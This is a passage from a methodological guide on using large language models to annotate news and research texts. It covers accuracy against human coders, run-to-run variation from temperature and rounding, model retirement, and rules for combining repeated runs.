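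Some of the remaining errors come from how the categories are defined. One article quotes the head of research and development at a company, and GPT-3.5, using the tuned prompt, classified him under science. Under the codebook, he belongs in advocacy because he represents his firm's interests. Another article quotes a company boss who posts 400 to 500 parcels of sterile maggots a month. Even with the recogniser's help, the model chose "other", when the correct category was again advocacy. Both of the model's answers fit the ordinary meaning of the category names. The human coders also had trouble agreeing, with an alpha of 0.63 for six categories that reached 0.77 only after the team merged researchers, science administrators and medical experts into one.

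Among the newer models the team tested, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest with the split. GPT-4o, tested in September 2024, did no better, although its answers hardly changed between repeated runs. Its precision was 0.96 for scientists but 0.23 for "other", because it wrongly put many scientists and advocates in that category.

More recent models may need less help. Zhu and colleagues gave models and trained research assistants the same encyclopedia profile of each official, to test the coding of political biographies separately from the search for sources. The two Qwen models came close to the assistants' F1 and recall, though one had lower precision. The best model cost 13 cents per official, against $6.25 for a skilled coder. But splitting the task is still worth trying on news articles, which name many people and scatter their jobs across paragraphs, whereas an encyclopedia profile presents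 one person's career in order.

### Towns in Spanish news

*LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) used 210 Spanish articles about a 2012 programme that paid off local governments' debts. Coders listed the municipalities in each article, counted them, said whether the article criticised the local government, and identified who criticised whom. Four models answered all the questions in a single prompt: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and July 2024. For comparison, 146 students at a Spanish university each read three articles.

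For the list of municipalities, the researchers corrected misspellings and then averaged F1 over articles, so the score is a macro-average with light normalisation. All four models beat the students on this and every other task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, though often only marginally better than GPT-4 Turbo. The students also disagreed a lot with each other. When two students read the same article, the F1 of one's list against the other's averaged only 0.67.

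A stricter measure is how often an answer is identical to the experts'. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached at least 70% on listing, counting and detecting criticism, and the students did not. A second expert's list matched the first expert's exactly for 84% of articles, even though the second had received the first one's answers along with the article. Some towns are hard to identify because they share a name with their province. "Barcelona", for example, may mean the city council or the provincial administration.

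The scores for who criticised whom are harder to interpret. Several labels could be correct for one article, such as "a councillor from the governing party" and the name of that party, but the models had to choose one, and any correct label counted. Bermejo and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the results. The scores also don't reflect how errors would compound in a study that needed both the councillor's position and the party, because the two would have to be scored together.

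In August 2025, the researchers added instructions to the prompt for the two OpenAI models, including a note on distinguishing municipalities from provinces. This produced no systematic improvement.

### Nine facts about each attack

The Global Terrorism Database records attacks around the world from news reports. For *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the database's trained staff code nine facts about each attack, for 212 groups of reports, and compared the staff's answers with those of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The first column of scores shows agreement after normalising capitals, punctuation and spaces. The second uses a looser rule based on shared words.

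| Fact | Normalised match | Looser match |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Number wounded | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Number killed | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Type of weapon | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Specific weapon | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Type of attack | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Perpetrator | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Target | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Location | 0.24 | 0.57 |

Averaged over all nine, the model agreed with an expert 55% of the time under the normalised rule, the same rate at which two experts agreed with each other. That is a modest achievement when the experts agree on only about half of the answers, and the rates varied widely across the nine.

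The low score for location is mostly due to a difference in definition. The database requires the most specific place, but the basic prompt didn't specify this. For an attack in Myanmar, the model returned the administrative area, while the experts' answer was the village. A looser matching rule gives some credit for such answers, but a researcher who plots attacks on a map would still put them in the wrong place. Adding the database's definitions to the prompt significantly improved six of the nine facts, including location. In the Spanish study, extra instructions didn't help, perhaps because the original prompt already spelled out the questions.

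Facts can also be missing from the reports, and the experts marked about a quarter of the fields as not available. True negatives can therefore be counted again, because every field is either available or not. Gu and colleagues tested eight other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, and told them to answer "NA" when the information was absent. Seven of the eight did so for only 20% to 39% of the missing facts, and Mixtral 8x7B, the oldest, did so for 3%. The model that was best at telling available fields from missing ones was right 75.3% of the time, while a model that never answered "NA" would have been right 74.6% of the time.

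Between 20% and 25% of the values each model supplied were for facts the experts could not find, so precision on the fields the model filled in cannot exceed 80%, even if every other value is right. Some of these values may be sensible inferences that the experts were too cautious to make. Others may come from a different attack in the same news digest, or from information about the event in the model's training data. Scoring only the fields the experts filled in would hide this problem.

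Before coding an attack, someone has to decide which reports describe it, which means merging duplicates at the level of events. Experts built 371 groups from 500 documents. GPT-4o mini reproduced 105 of the groups exactly when it compared documents in pairs, and 203 when it first split digests into separate incidents. The extra step nearly doubled the number of exact matches, but 45% of the groups were still wrong in some way. An extra report in a group can introduce the wrong death toll or town.

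Reports of the same attack can also conflict. An early report may list five injured and a later one at least eight, so the codebook needs a rule for which count to use.

### Thirteen models on the sources in news stories

Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested models on a task similar to the Karlsruhe team's. In 43 American news stories, trained students at Santa Clara University marked 645 statements that the reporter had attributed to a source. For each statement, they recorded the source's type, name, formal title and justification (the text explaining why the reporter included the source). Thirteen models received the same instructions at temperature zero, and the table shows eight of them.

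| Model (year of release) | Statements found | Name right, if found | Found with the right name | Justification right, if found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 84% | 80% | 67% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 80% | 83% | 66% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 78% | 87% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 77% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 76% | 90% | 68% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 74% | 85% | 63% | 41% |
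| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 65% | 85% | 55% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 62% | 88% | 54% | 49% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it. The other columns come from Vincent and colleagues, who describe names and titles as strengths of current models. But when a model misses a statement, it also misses the name, title and justification that go with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 62% of the statements and named 88% of the sources, so the scores for names must cover only the statements that a model found. No model both finds the statement and names its source correctly for more than about 68% of all statements.

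The product also changes the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most statements but had the lowest score for names of all 13 models, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro ties with it on the product. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably scored low on names because a model that finds more statements also finds harder ones, in which the source is less obvious. A model that returns only easy statements scores well on every attribute, so attribute scores are not comparable between models that found different entities.

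The column of statements found works like recall, but the scoreboard doesn't include precision, so a model could raise its score by marking too much. The sample of 43 stories is also small. The standard deviation of the statement scores was 0.09 to 0.17. If that is the spread across stories, each score has a margin of error of about 3 to 5 points, and the differences among the top four or five models could be due to chance.

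No model got more than 56% of the justifications right, though the gold labels may account for some of the errors. For one man in a story on voting rights, the students had chosen a passage about when he might first be able to vote. GPT-4.1 chose a sentence about his job and the end of his probation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the description of him as a former felon who had regained his rights. Both models' choices also explain why a reporter would quote him. Annotators have to judge the reporter's reasons, and a long story can contain several good answers.

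The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, with its reasoning switched off. Current models would probably score higher, but it would take a new test to find out how much.

### Which entities go missing

Models rarely miss a full name next to "said" and quotation marks, but in Vincent and colleagues' examples they miss sources without names and statements without quotation marks. Three models overlooked a sentence that began "Several of them said", about people arrested after voting. Two of the three also missed a sentence in which a university official "stressed" that she was speaking for herself, and the third returned a different sentence about her. Unnamed groups and individuals account for a tenth of the 645 statements. They are often ordinary people affected by an event, so a study of whose voices the press includes would miss some of those voices.

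Accuracy also varies by entity type. *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) reports that ready-made recognisers did well on people, organisations and countries but poorly on laws and products. Most of these recognisers predate today's language models, and those with more recent designs handled laws and products better. A single F1 score can hide such gaps if most entities are people, so researchers should score each type separately and state how many examples of each the gold list contains.

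Names inside other names are also hard to annotate. "University of Lima" contains "Lima", so researchers have to decide in the codebook whether the city counts as a second entity. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, open models trained further for the task averaged an F1 of 0.91 on two collections without such nesting and 0.80 on two collections with it. The answer format mattered even more. Three models that had to return the position of each name in the text scored only 0.44 to 0.58 on the collections without nesting and 0.27 to 0.35 on those with it, probably because language models are bad at counting characters. It is safer to ask for the name itself and let a script find its position.

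Early models were weak at recognizing less famous people and unfamiliar spellings. In 2023, the GDELT Project asked ChatGPT to identify the names in a sentence about Edgars Rinkēvičs, then about to become president of Latvia. It succeeded with the Latvian spelling. With "Rinkevics", the spelling most English-language media use, it failed three times and didn't even return "China", which was also in the sentence. The prompt asked for a matching Wikipedia page, so one unknown name led to an empty answer. That model is now outdated, but a team can easily test for the same failure by including some articles with foreign and little-known names in its gold set and checking them as a separate group.

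These measurements require a gold list that contains the entities models tend to miss. Coders should read whole articles and write down every entity the codebook covers, without starting from a recogniser's or model's list. They will still overlook some names, as the Spanish experts did, so they should check every apparent false positive against the text before counting it, and add the real names to the gold list. If the study compares several models, coders should check the extra names from all of them, or the corrections will favour the model whose answers they checked.

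## Repeated runs as a test of reliability

Researchers usually calculate precision, recall and F1 from a single run of the model. If they run it again on the same articles with the same prompt, some labels may change, and the scores will change with them. A repeated run shows how many labels change. It is the cheapest check available because it needs no human coders, but it tests only reliability.

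### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score z for every token it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which the researcher can often set. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" 40% for a borderline story. Two runs will then agree only 52% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to 69%, and at 0.2 to 88%. At zero, the software takes the most probable token, so the answer should always be "Yes".

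Hosted models' outputs still vary at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A provider's server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order of the additions. The model's scores for an article therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is.

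The lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test for a job that normally took 26.

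A one-word label leaves less room for such differences than a long answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding can flip the label only when the two top scores are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compares several models, graphics processors and batch sizes, reports that the effect is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

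Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, asking it to choose between two business models, and the probability of the first option ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. They report that this spread persists at temperature zero. Every value was above one half, however, so the label at temperature zero would have been the same all 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the chance of getting the other label would have varied between 8% and 32%.

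Longer replies vary more visibly. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time. These figures count any change in the reply, including changes that would not affect a label. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem more prone to variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning and change the answer.

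Some newer models don't let researchers set the temperature to zero. GPT-5 mini, for example, accepts only the default value of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Researchers can sometimes set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed doesn't prevent differences that come from the server.

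### Four different comparisons

Researchers can repeat a run with nothing changed, or they can change the prompt's wording, the model version, or the model itself. People call all of these reliability tests, but they support different conclusions.

| What changes | What high agreement supports | What low agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A rerun soon afterwards would give nearly the same dataset | Many texts are borderline for this model and prompt |
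| Wording of the prompt, with the same meaning | The labels don't hinge on one phrasing | The model reads the rule differently depending on how the researcher puts it |
| Release of the model | The new release can probably continue the study | Scores measured on the old release no longer apply |
| The model | Several models read the codebook in the same way | The codebook is unclear, or at least one model is weak |

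*What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, a 2026 paper on social-science labelling, uses the term inter-prompt reliability for agreement across reworded prompts. This agreement can be poor even when repeated runs of the same prompt agree. When Camuffo and colleagues restructured the clauses of their question without changing its meaning, the results differed from those of the other phrasings by 8 to 28 percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only 3 points, which could be chance. The larger shifts can alter a study's regression results, and rerunning a single prompt would not reveal them.

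Camuffo and colleagues also gave the choice to six models, 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the first business model every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it only 15% of the time. That is a real disagreement, but the study's average kappa of 0.026 adds little evidence of it. Kappa is high when two coders distinguish between items in the same way, and here every choice concerned the same pair of descriptions. Camuffo and colleagues concede that the measure is meant for distinct items.

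### Measuring agreement across runs

Suppose a model answers the question about corporate positions on immigration for 100 articles, five times each.

| Answers in five runs | Articles |
|---|---|
| Yes every time | 8 |
| No every time | 88 |
| Yes in four, three, two and one of the runs | 4 (one article each) |

Across the five runs, 96% of articles received the same label every time. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between the runs, with each run counted as a coder. Five runs give ten pairs of labels per article, and in the four articles whose labels changed, 4, 6, 6 and 4 of those pairs differ.

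Observed disagreement = 20 / 1,000 = 0.020

Expected disagreement = 2 × 50 × 450 / (500 × 499) = 0.180

alpha = 1 − 0.020 / 0.180 = 0.89

Alpha is lower because most of the stability comes from 88 articles that were easy to label "no" and received that label in every run. Of the 12 articles that received a "yes" in at least one run, four received different labels in different runs.

The share of articles whose label never changes also depends on the number of runs. An article that the model labels "yes" in 90% of runs has an 82% chance of keeping one label through two runs, 59% through five and 35% through ten. Researchers therefore can't compare this share between a study with two runs and a study with ten. Alpha doesn't fall as runs are added, because it averages over pairs of runs.

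For extracted lists, a common measure is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either:

J = items in both / items in at least one

For the invented vaccine story, one run returns World Health Organization, Maria Lopez, Ministry of Health and Moderna. Another returns World Health Organization, Maria Lopez, Ministry of Health, Pfizer and University of Lima. Three names are in both lists and six are in at least one, so J is 0.50. Names that neither run returned don't enter the calculation, just as true negatives don't enter F1. J is lower than F1, which would be 0.67 if one list served as the reference for the other. The two are linked by F1 = 2J / (1 + J).

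### Twenty classifications of each person

The Karlsruhe team that classified people in German science coverage also tested how stable GPT-4o was. In September 2024, they ran two releases of the model, dated 13 May and 6 August, ten times each at temperature zero on the people named in the same 200 articles. Alpha was 0.97 for the May release (95% interval 0.95 to 0.98), 0.98 for the August release (0.96 to 0.99) and 0.98 across all 20 runs.

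The combined figure is good evidence that the two releases agreed. Of the 190 pairs among the 20 runs, 100 compare one release with the other, so any large difference between the releases would have pulled the combined alpha below the separate ones. The team concludes that the result eases worries about model updates, but this seems too broad. The releases were three months apart, the team ran both in the same month, and a separate program had already found the names, so the model could vary only in its choice among four categories.

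GPT-4o also made serious errors, and its precision for the category "other" was only 0.23. Since its answers barely changed between runs, it probably repeated most of these mistakes every time. Without gold labels, a researcher would have seen an alpha of 0.97 and no sign of these errors.

Stability also differs between questions. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, had GPT-4 label 200 *New York Times* articles 25 times, using articles from a project that codes protests. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between articles rather than between runs. It was 0.934 for whether police were present but 0.518 for the size of the protest on a six-step scale, so nearly half of the variation in the size labels came from rerunning the prompt. In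 a separate test against the project's human codes, accuracy was also higher for police presence (84%) than for size (about 50%). Newspapers often give no number for a crowd, so the model may have been guessing.

Lin and Zhang suggest at least 25 runs on a development sample, and breaking a complex question into several yes-or-no questions.

### Cohort names in 5,254 abstracts

Sturm, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature*, looked for cohorts (groups of people whom researchers study together) that could help explain the genetics of aggression in young people. They had GPT-4o read 5,254 titles and abstracts and return the name of any relevant cohort. The Jaccard coefficient between two independent runs was 0.85.

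The comparison checked whether the two runs found at least one name in the same abstracts, so runs that took different names from an abstract would still count as agreeing. Agreement on the names themselves was probably lower. A coefficient of 0.85 corresponds to an F1 of 0.92, so if the two runs flagged similar numbers of abstracts, each missed about 8% of those the other flagged. The full search flagged 476 abstracts, and if the two runs flagged about that many between them, some 70 were flagged in only one run. Percent agreement would still be about 99%, because both runs rejected the vast majority of abstracts.

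Sturm and colleagues also had two people label 199 random abstracts and kept the 176 on which they agreed. The model flagged 20 of the 26 abstracts both people had marked as containing a cohort, and none of the others, for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.77. With so few positives, the interval for recall runs from 0.58 to 0.89. Most of the misses were at the edge of the topic or outside it, such as studies of adults. The two people tended to include any named study, while the model applied the topic restriction more strictly. Two runs that both apply it strictly will agree on those abstracts, even though they differ from the human labels.

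### Planning the number of runs and texts

Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, adapt a formula from psychology, where researchers plan how many subjects to rate:

number of texts = z² × C / E²

E is the margin of error, which they set at 0.10, and z reflects the confidence level (1.645 for 90%). C comes from published tables and depends on the agreement measure, the number of categories and the number of runs. For a question with two answers and five runs, the formula gives 847 texts for percent agreement. For two other measures that correct for chance, it gives 216 (Gwet's AC1) and 1,317 (the Brennan-Prediger coefficient). They recommend using the largest figure. They chose five runs because an odd number makes ties less likely and three would give only a coarse measure of agreement.

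These figures include a correction for testing up to seven models at once. Without it, the same formula gives about 600 texts instead of 1,317, which may still be more than one team needs. If 95% of texts keep their label, a random sample of 200 estimates that share to within about 3 percentage points. A rare category needs a larger sample because the stability of the few relevant texts matters most.

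Megahed and colleagues had fourteen models label 1,350 financial news articles, half positive and half negative. Each model judged whether each story would help or hurt the company's share price the next day, and did so five times at temperature zero. Most models gave the same label in all five runs for 88% to 98% of articles. The two exceptions were versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, at 86% and 76.2%. Agreement between different models was typically above 0.70.

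About 2.4% of the replies were unusable, for example "neutral" when the prompt allowed only positive or negative. If an article gets two positive labels and three unusable replies, agreement is 100% if the researcher drops the unusable replies and 40% if the researcher counts them as disagreements. It makes sense to report both figures, since dropping unusable replies raises a model's agreement score when it fails on hard texts.

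The models matched a news service's own labels for 76% to 88% of articles. This is a fairly weak test, because the service assigns those labels from keywords in the title and subtitle. When Megahed and colleagues checked the models' labels against whether the shares had beaten the market on the next trading day, every model performed at chance level. The labels were stable and tolerable as a measure of a story's tone, but useless as forecasts, which is what the prompt had asked for. Share prices are notoriously hard to predict, so this failure reflects the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the models.

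### When the provider replaces the model

Several runs in one week can't show whether results will be reproducible after the provider retires the model. Conway and colleagues set the temperature to zero "to maximize replicability" and developed their first prompt on the GPT-3.5 release gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. OpenAI then withdrew that release, and its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, marked 119 of the test articles instead of 95. The researchers could not reproduce the 95, so they developed their second prompt on the 119.

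The Jaccard coefficient between the two lists is at most 95/119, or 0.80, and it is lower if the new release dropped any of the 95 articles. Conway and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and report virtually the same results as with GPT-3.5, but two models can have similar scores and still mark different articles.

A team that has to switch to a new model release should test it against its gold labels before using it. Camuffo and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts for this purpose and rerunning the model on them before and after any version change.

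Under OpenAI's policy, a model scheduled for retirement keeps working until its shutdown date, then stops accepting requests through the standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that a group of image models received notice in June 2026, with removal planned for December. Peer review can easily take longer than those six months.

Models can also change without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider may put a new version behind an unchanged name, and notes that OpenAI offers a system_fingerprint field to help users track such changes. Researchers can also monitor the probabilities behind the answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), GPT-4.1's token probabilities for a one-letter prompt fluctuated over two weeks. Because a difference between two single requests is therefore not enough to show that the model has changed, the paper applies a statistical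 test to many requests.

### What to record

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Provider and dated identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | "GPT-4o" alone covers several releases |
| Dates of every run | A hosted model can change under the same name |
| Temperature, seed, length limit and any reasoning setting | These affect the output, and some models accept only certain values |
| Complete prompt, including the codebook and examples | Small changes in wording can change labels |
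| Raw replies and the script that turned them into labels | Others can check the parsing and count refusals |

An undated model name can mislead. In *Deprecation notice*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, a user lists two dated releases of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, with the plain name "gpt-4o" pointing to the older one. Conway and colleagues give dated identifiers for two of their models but refer to the one that sorted stances by justification only as gpt-4.1. The forum list has just one dated release under that name, so the omission probably does little harm.

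Raw replies are especially valuable when a model can no longer be run. Anyone can still see which articles it marked, score its replies against new gold labels and compare them with a newer model's output. Lin and Zhang ask researchers to deposit the replies along with the prompt, model and settings, after removing sensitive information.

### The case for open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Stoltz and colleagues recommend starting with such models because researchers can keep and share a frozen copy, whereas nobody can guarantee continued access to a commercial model. Fang and colleagues suggest running open-weight models locally for projects that need long-term archival stability. If the withdrawn GPT-3.5 release had been open-weight, Conway and colleagues could have run it again.

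Open-source models come with their training data and code, unlike models with only open weights. Researchers can rerun an annotation with the weights alone, but they need the training data to find out whether it included the test texts.

Identical weights don't guarantee identical answers either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that outputs can change with the batch size and with the number and type of graphics processors, even at temperature zero. Teams that run a model themselves should also record the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size. Unlike users of a hosted model, they can hold all of these fixed.

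An open model may also be less accurate. When Lin and Zhang ran a compressed version of Llama 3 8B on their own computer, it was right about police presence 76% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4 with the same style of prompt. It got protest activities right in 10% of articles, compared with 41% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, so these results are a poor guide to the gap between current ones. A team can measure that gap by scoring an open and a hosted model on the same gold labels. If the hosted model is clearly better, the team can use it for the main results and also publish labels from the open model, which later researchers can rerun.

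## Combining repeated runs by union, majority vote or human review

A team that runs the same prompt three times on each article gets three labels per article but needs one for the dataset. It can keep the first run and use the other two only to measure reliability, or it can combine all three. Under the union rule, the team accepts a positive label or an extracted name if any run produced it. Under the majority rule, it accepts the label or name if more than half of the runs produced it. Under the human-review rule, it keeps the labels on which all runs agree and has a person review the other articles.

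### If errors were independent

Suppose the model misses a relevant article with probability m and wrongly accepts an irrelevant one with probability f. Errors are independent if a mistake in one run doesn't make the same mistake in the next run any more likely. After k runs, the union would then give:

Share of relevant articles missed = m^k

Share of irrelevant articles accepted = 1 − (1 − f)^k

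Misses shrink quickly while false positives accumulate. A majority of three runs would give:

Share of relevant articles missed = 3m² − 2m³

Share of irrelevant articles accepted = 3f² − 2f³

If the human reviewer is always right, the only errors left are those that all k runs make, which are m^k of the relevant articles and f^k of the irrelevant ones.

Repeated runs use the same model, text and codebook, so a model that makes an error on an article will probably make it again. Combining runs can remove intermittent errors, which appear in only some runs, but not persistent errors, which the model makes on the same item in every run.

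### Three runs on 1,000 articles

In this invented case, 100 of 1,000 articles are relevant.

| Articles | Number | How often the model marks them as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 70 | Every run |
| Relevant | 20 | Half of the runs |
| Relevant | 10 | Never |
| Irrelevant | 9 | Every run |
| Irrelevant | 90 | One run in ten |
| Irrelevant | 801 | Never |

On average, one run finds 70 + 10 = 80 relevant articles and wrongly marks 9 + 9 = 18 others, so recall is 80% and precision is 80/98, or 82%. For three runs:

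Union, relevant articles = 70 + 20 × (1 − 0.5³) = 87.5

Union, false positives = 9 + 90 × (1 − 0.9³) = 33.4

Majority, relevant articles = 70 + 20 × 0.5 = 80

Majority, false positives = 9 + 90 × (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) = 11.5

The last two columns show what the formulas for independent errors predict from a miss rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| Rule | Recall | Precision | Recall if independent | Precision if independent |
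|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| Union of three | 87.5% | 72% | 99% | 65% |
| Majority of three | 80% | 87% | 90% | 99% |
| Human settles disagreements among three | 87.5% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

The union of three runs misses one relevant article in eight, although it was supposed to find almost all of them. Ten runs would raise recall only to just under 90%, and precision would fall to 57%. Recall can't go higher because the model never finds the last ten articles. Going from one run to three adds about two false positives for every relevant article gained, while going from three to ten adds about 14.

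Majority voting leaves recall unchanged here, because the model finds the borderline articles in half of its runs. If it found them in only 30% of runs, a majority vote over three runs would find them 22% of the time, which would lower recall slightly. Voting pushes each article towards the label the model usually gives it, whether or not that label is right.

Human review does best in this example and takes little work, since the three runs disagree on about 39 of the 1,000 articles, 15 of them relevant. If a reviewer labels those 39 correctly, recall matches that of the union and precision is better than that of the majority vote. Nine false positives remain because all three runs mark them as relevant, so nobody reviews them.

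### Why the overlap between runs looks reassuring

Applying the overlap formula that ecologists use to count animals to repeated runs may not give a reliable estimate of how much the model missed. In the example, two runs each find 80 relevant articles, and 75 appear in both.

Estimated number of relevant articles = 80 × 80 / 75 = 85

The two runs together have already found 85 relevant articles, so the formula implies that none are missing, although 15 are. It fails because it assumes that every relevant article is equally easy to find. It would be right for the 20 borderline articles alone, because each run finds 10 of them, both find the same 5, and 10 × 10 / 5 is 20. With many runs, a team could pick out the borderline group and estimate its size this way, but the estimate would still omit the ten relevant articles that no run finds.

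More elaborate statistical methods have the same problem. A Dawid-Skene model estimates each annotator's error rates, and the probable true label of each text, from the pattern of agreement alone. Gun fitted one to his four models' labels for company annual reports. When all four labelled a report as stating no debt limit, the Dawid-Skene model estimated a probability below 0.0001 that the report did state one, but about 5% of such reports did.

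*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated ones is worth:

Effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. In the 1,000-article example, the correlation between the misses of two runs is 0.69, so three runs are equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs, and adding more runs never raises this above 1.5. Calculating ρ requires gold labels to identify the errors.

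### Sending disagreements to a person

Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024) ran an early test of the human-review rule on news in *Large language models as a substitute for human experts*. They used GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, to code tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy for whether they were political, how negative they were, their sentiment and their ideology. GPT-4 classified up to 95% of texts correctly, though it did worse on longer news articles. In their hybrid approach, a human expert chose the label for texts on which several GPT-4 runs disagreed, and accuracy rose.

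The result makes sense for a model whose answers vary, but the method may not help as much with a very stable one. In the Karlsruhe study of people named in science coverage, reviewing only the names on which GPT-4o's runs differed would have left most of its mistakes in the data.

Different models disagree with each other more than repeated runs of the same model do, so some teams review the disagreements between models instead. *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) classified 17,654 comments from peer reviews of 500 machine-learning papers, mainly by whether each comment assesses the paper's claims and methods or judges the value of its contribution. Three open-weight models each labelled every comment three times. A vote among each model's three runs gave one label per model, and a vote among the three models gave the final label.

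To validate the procedure, Na and Kim had five people code 470 other comments and took their most common answer as the reference. The models' final label matched it for 95.8% of comments on which the three models were unanimous and 56.5% of the rest. Overall agreement with the reference was 90.0%, so the models must have split on about 70 comments. About 30 of the 47 mismatches were among these split comments, and the other 17 were among the unanimous ones. If a person reviewed all the split comments and matched the reference on each, overall agreement would rise to about 96%.

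That is a good result for reading 15% of the comments, but more than a third of the mismatches would remain. Not all of them are clear model errors, since the five people were unanimous on only 352 comments. Still, precision for judgments of value, the less common category, was only 0.56 after all nine votes. The models applied that category to 75 comments, compared with 51 for the people.

The amount of human review depends heavily on the number of annotators and on what counts as a disagreement. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) had models from three vendors classify segments of 123 privacy policies. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models judge whether an answer in a conversation about images meant the same as a reference answer.

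| Labels compared | Share of items with any disagreement |
|---|---|
| Three runs of one model (invented example) | 4% |
| Four models (Gun) | 11% |
| Three models, main collection (Na and Kim) | 12% |
| Three models (*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*) | 22% |
| Eleven models (*Composition, Not Conversation*) | 72% |

With eleven models, at least one will disagree on almost any difficult item, so sending every disagreement to a person saves little work. The privacy study kept the workload down by taking the majority label and having its author review only the 1.3% of segments without a majority. But nobody then reread the 20.5% that split two to one, which probably contain many of the errors. As a compromise, a team with many models could review only the close votes.

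Reviewers who settle disagreements between runs should read the text without seeing the votes. Researchers can also examine why the runs differed. Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement among models to find borderline texts before annotating the whole collection, so that researchers can fix the codebook. Fixing one rule can settle hundreds of similar articles that would otherwise need correcting one by one.

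### Repeated passes in extraction

In extraction tasks, each run returns a list, and the team has to normalise names before counting votes. Otherwise, if three runs return "Maria Lopez", "Lopez" and "Dr Lopez", each spelling gets one vote. A majority vote then drops her even though every run found her, and a union lists her three times.

Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction*, tested how many passes are worth running. Their model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extracted varieties, genes, traits and other entities, and the relations between them, from texts on crops such as millet. Each pass used one of three prompts (strict, relaxed or balanced) and a random selection of worked examples. They kept the entities and relations that appeared in more than half of the passes. Their score combines F1, precision and recall, and relations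 count for 60% of it.

| Passes per document | Score on 100 test documents |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.481 |
| 45 | 0.520 |
| 180 | 0.521 |

Most of the gain came from relations, whose score rose from 0.310 to 0.370, while the score for entities rose only from 0.735 to 0.746. A team that needs only names would therefore have gained little from the many extra passes. The benefit might be larger for a team mapping who is connected to whom, although news articles are quite different from crop research.

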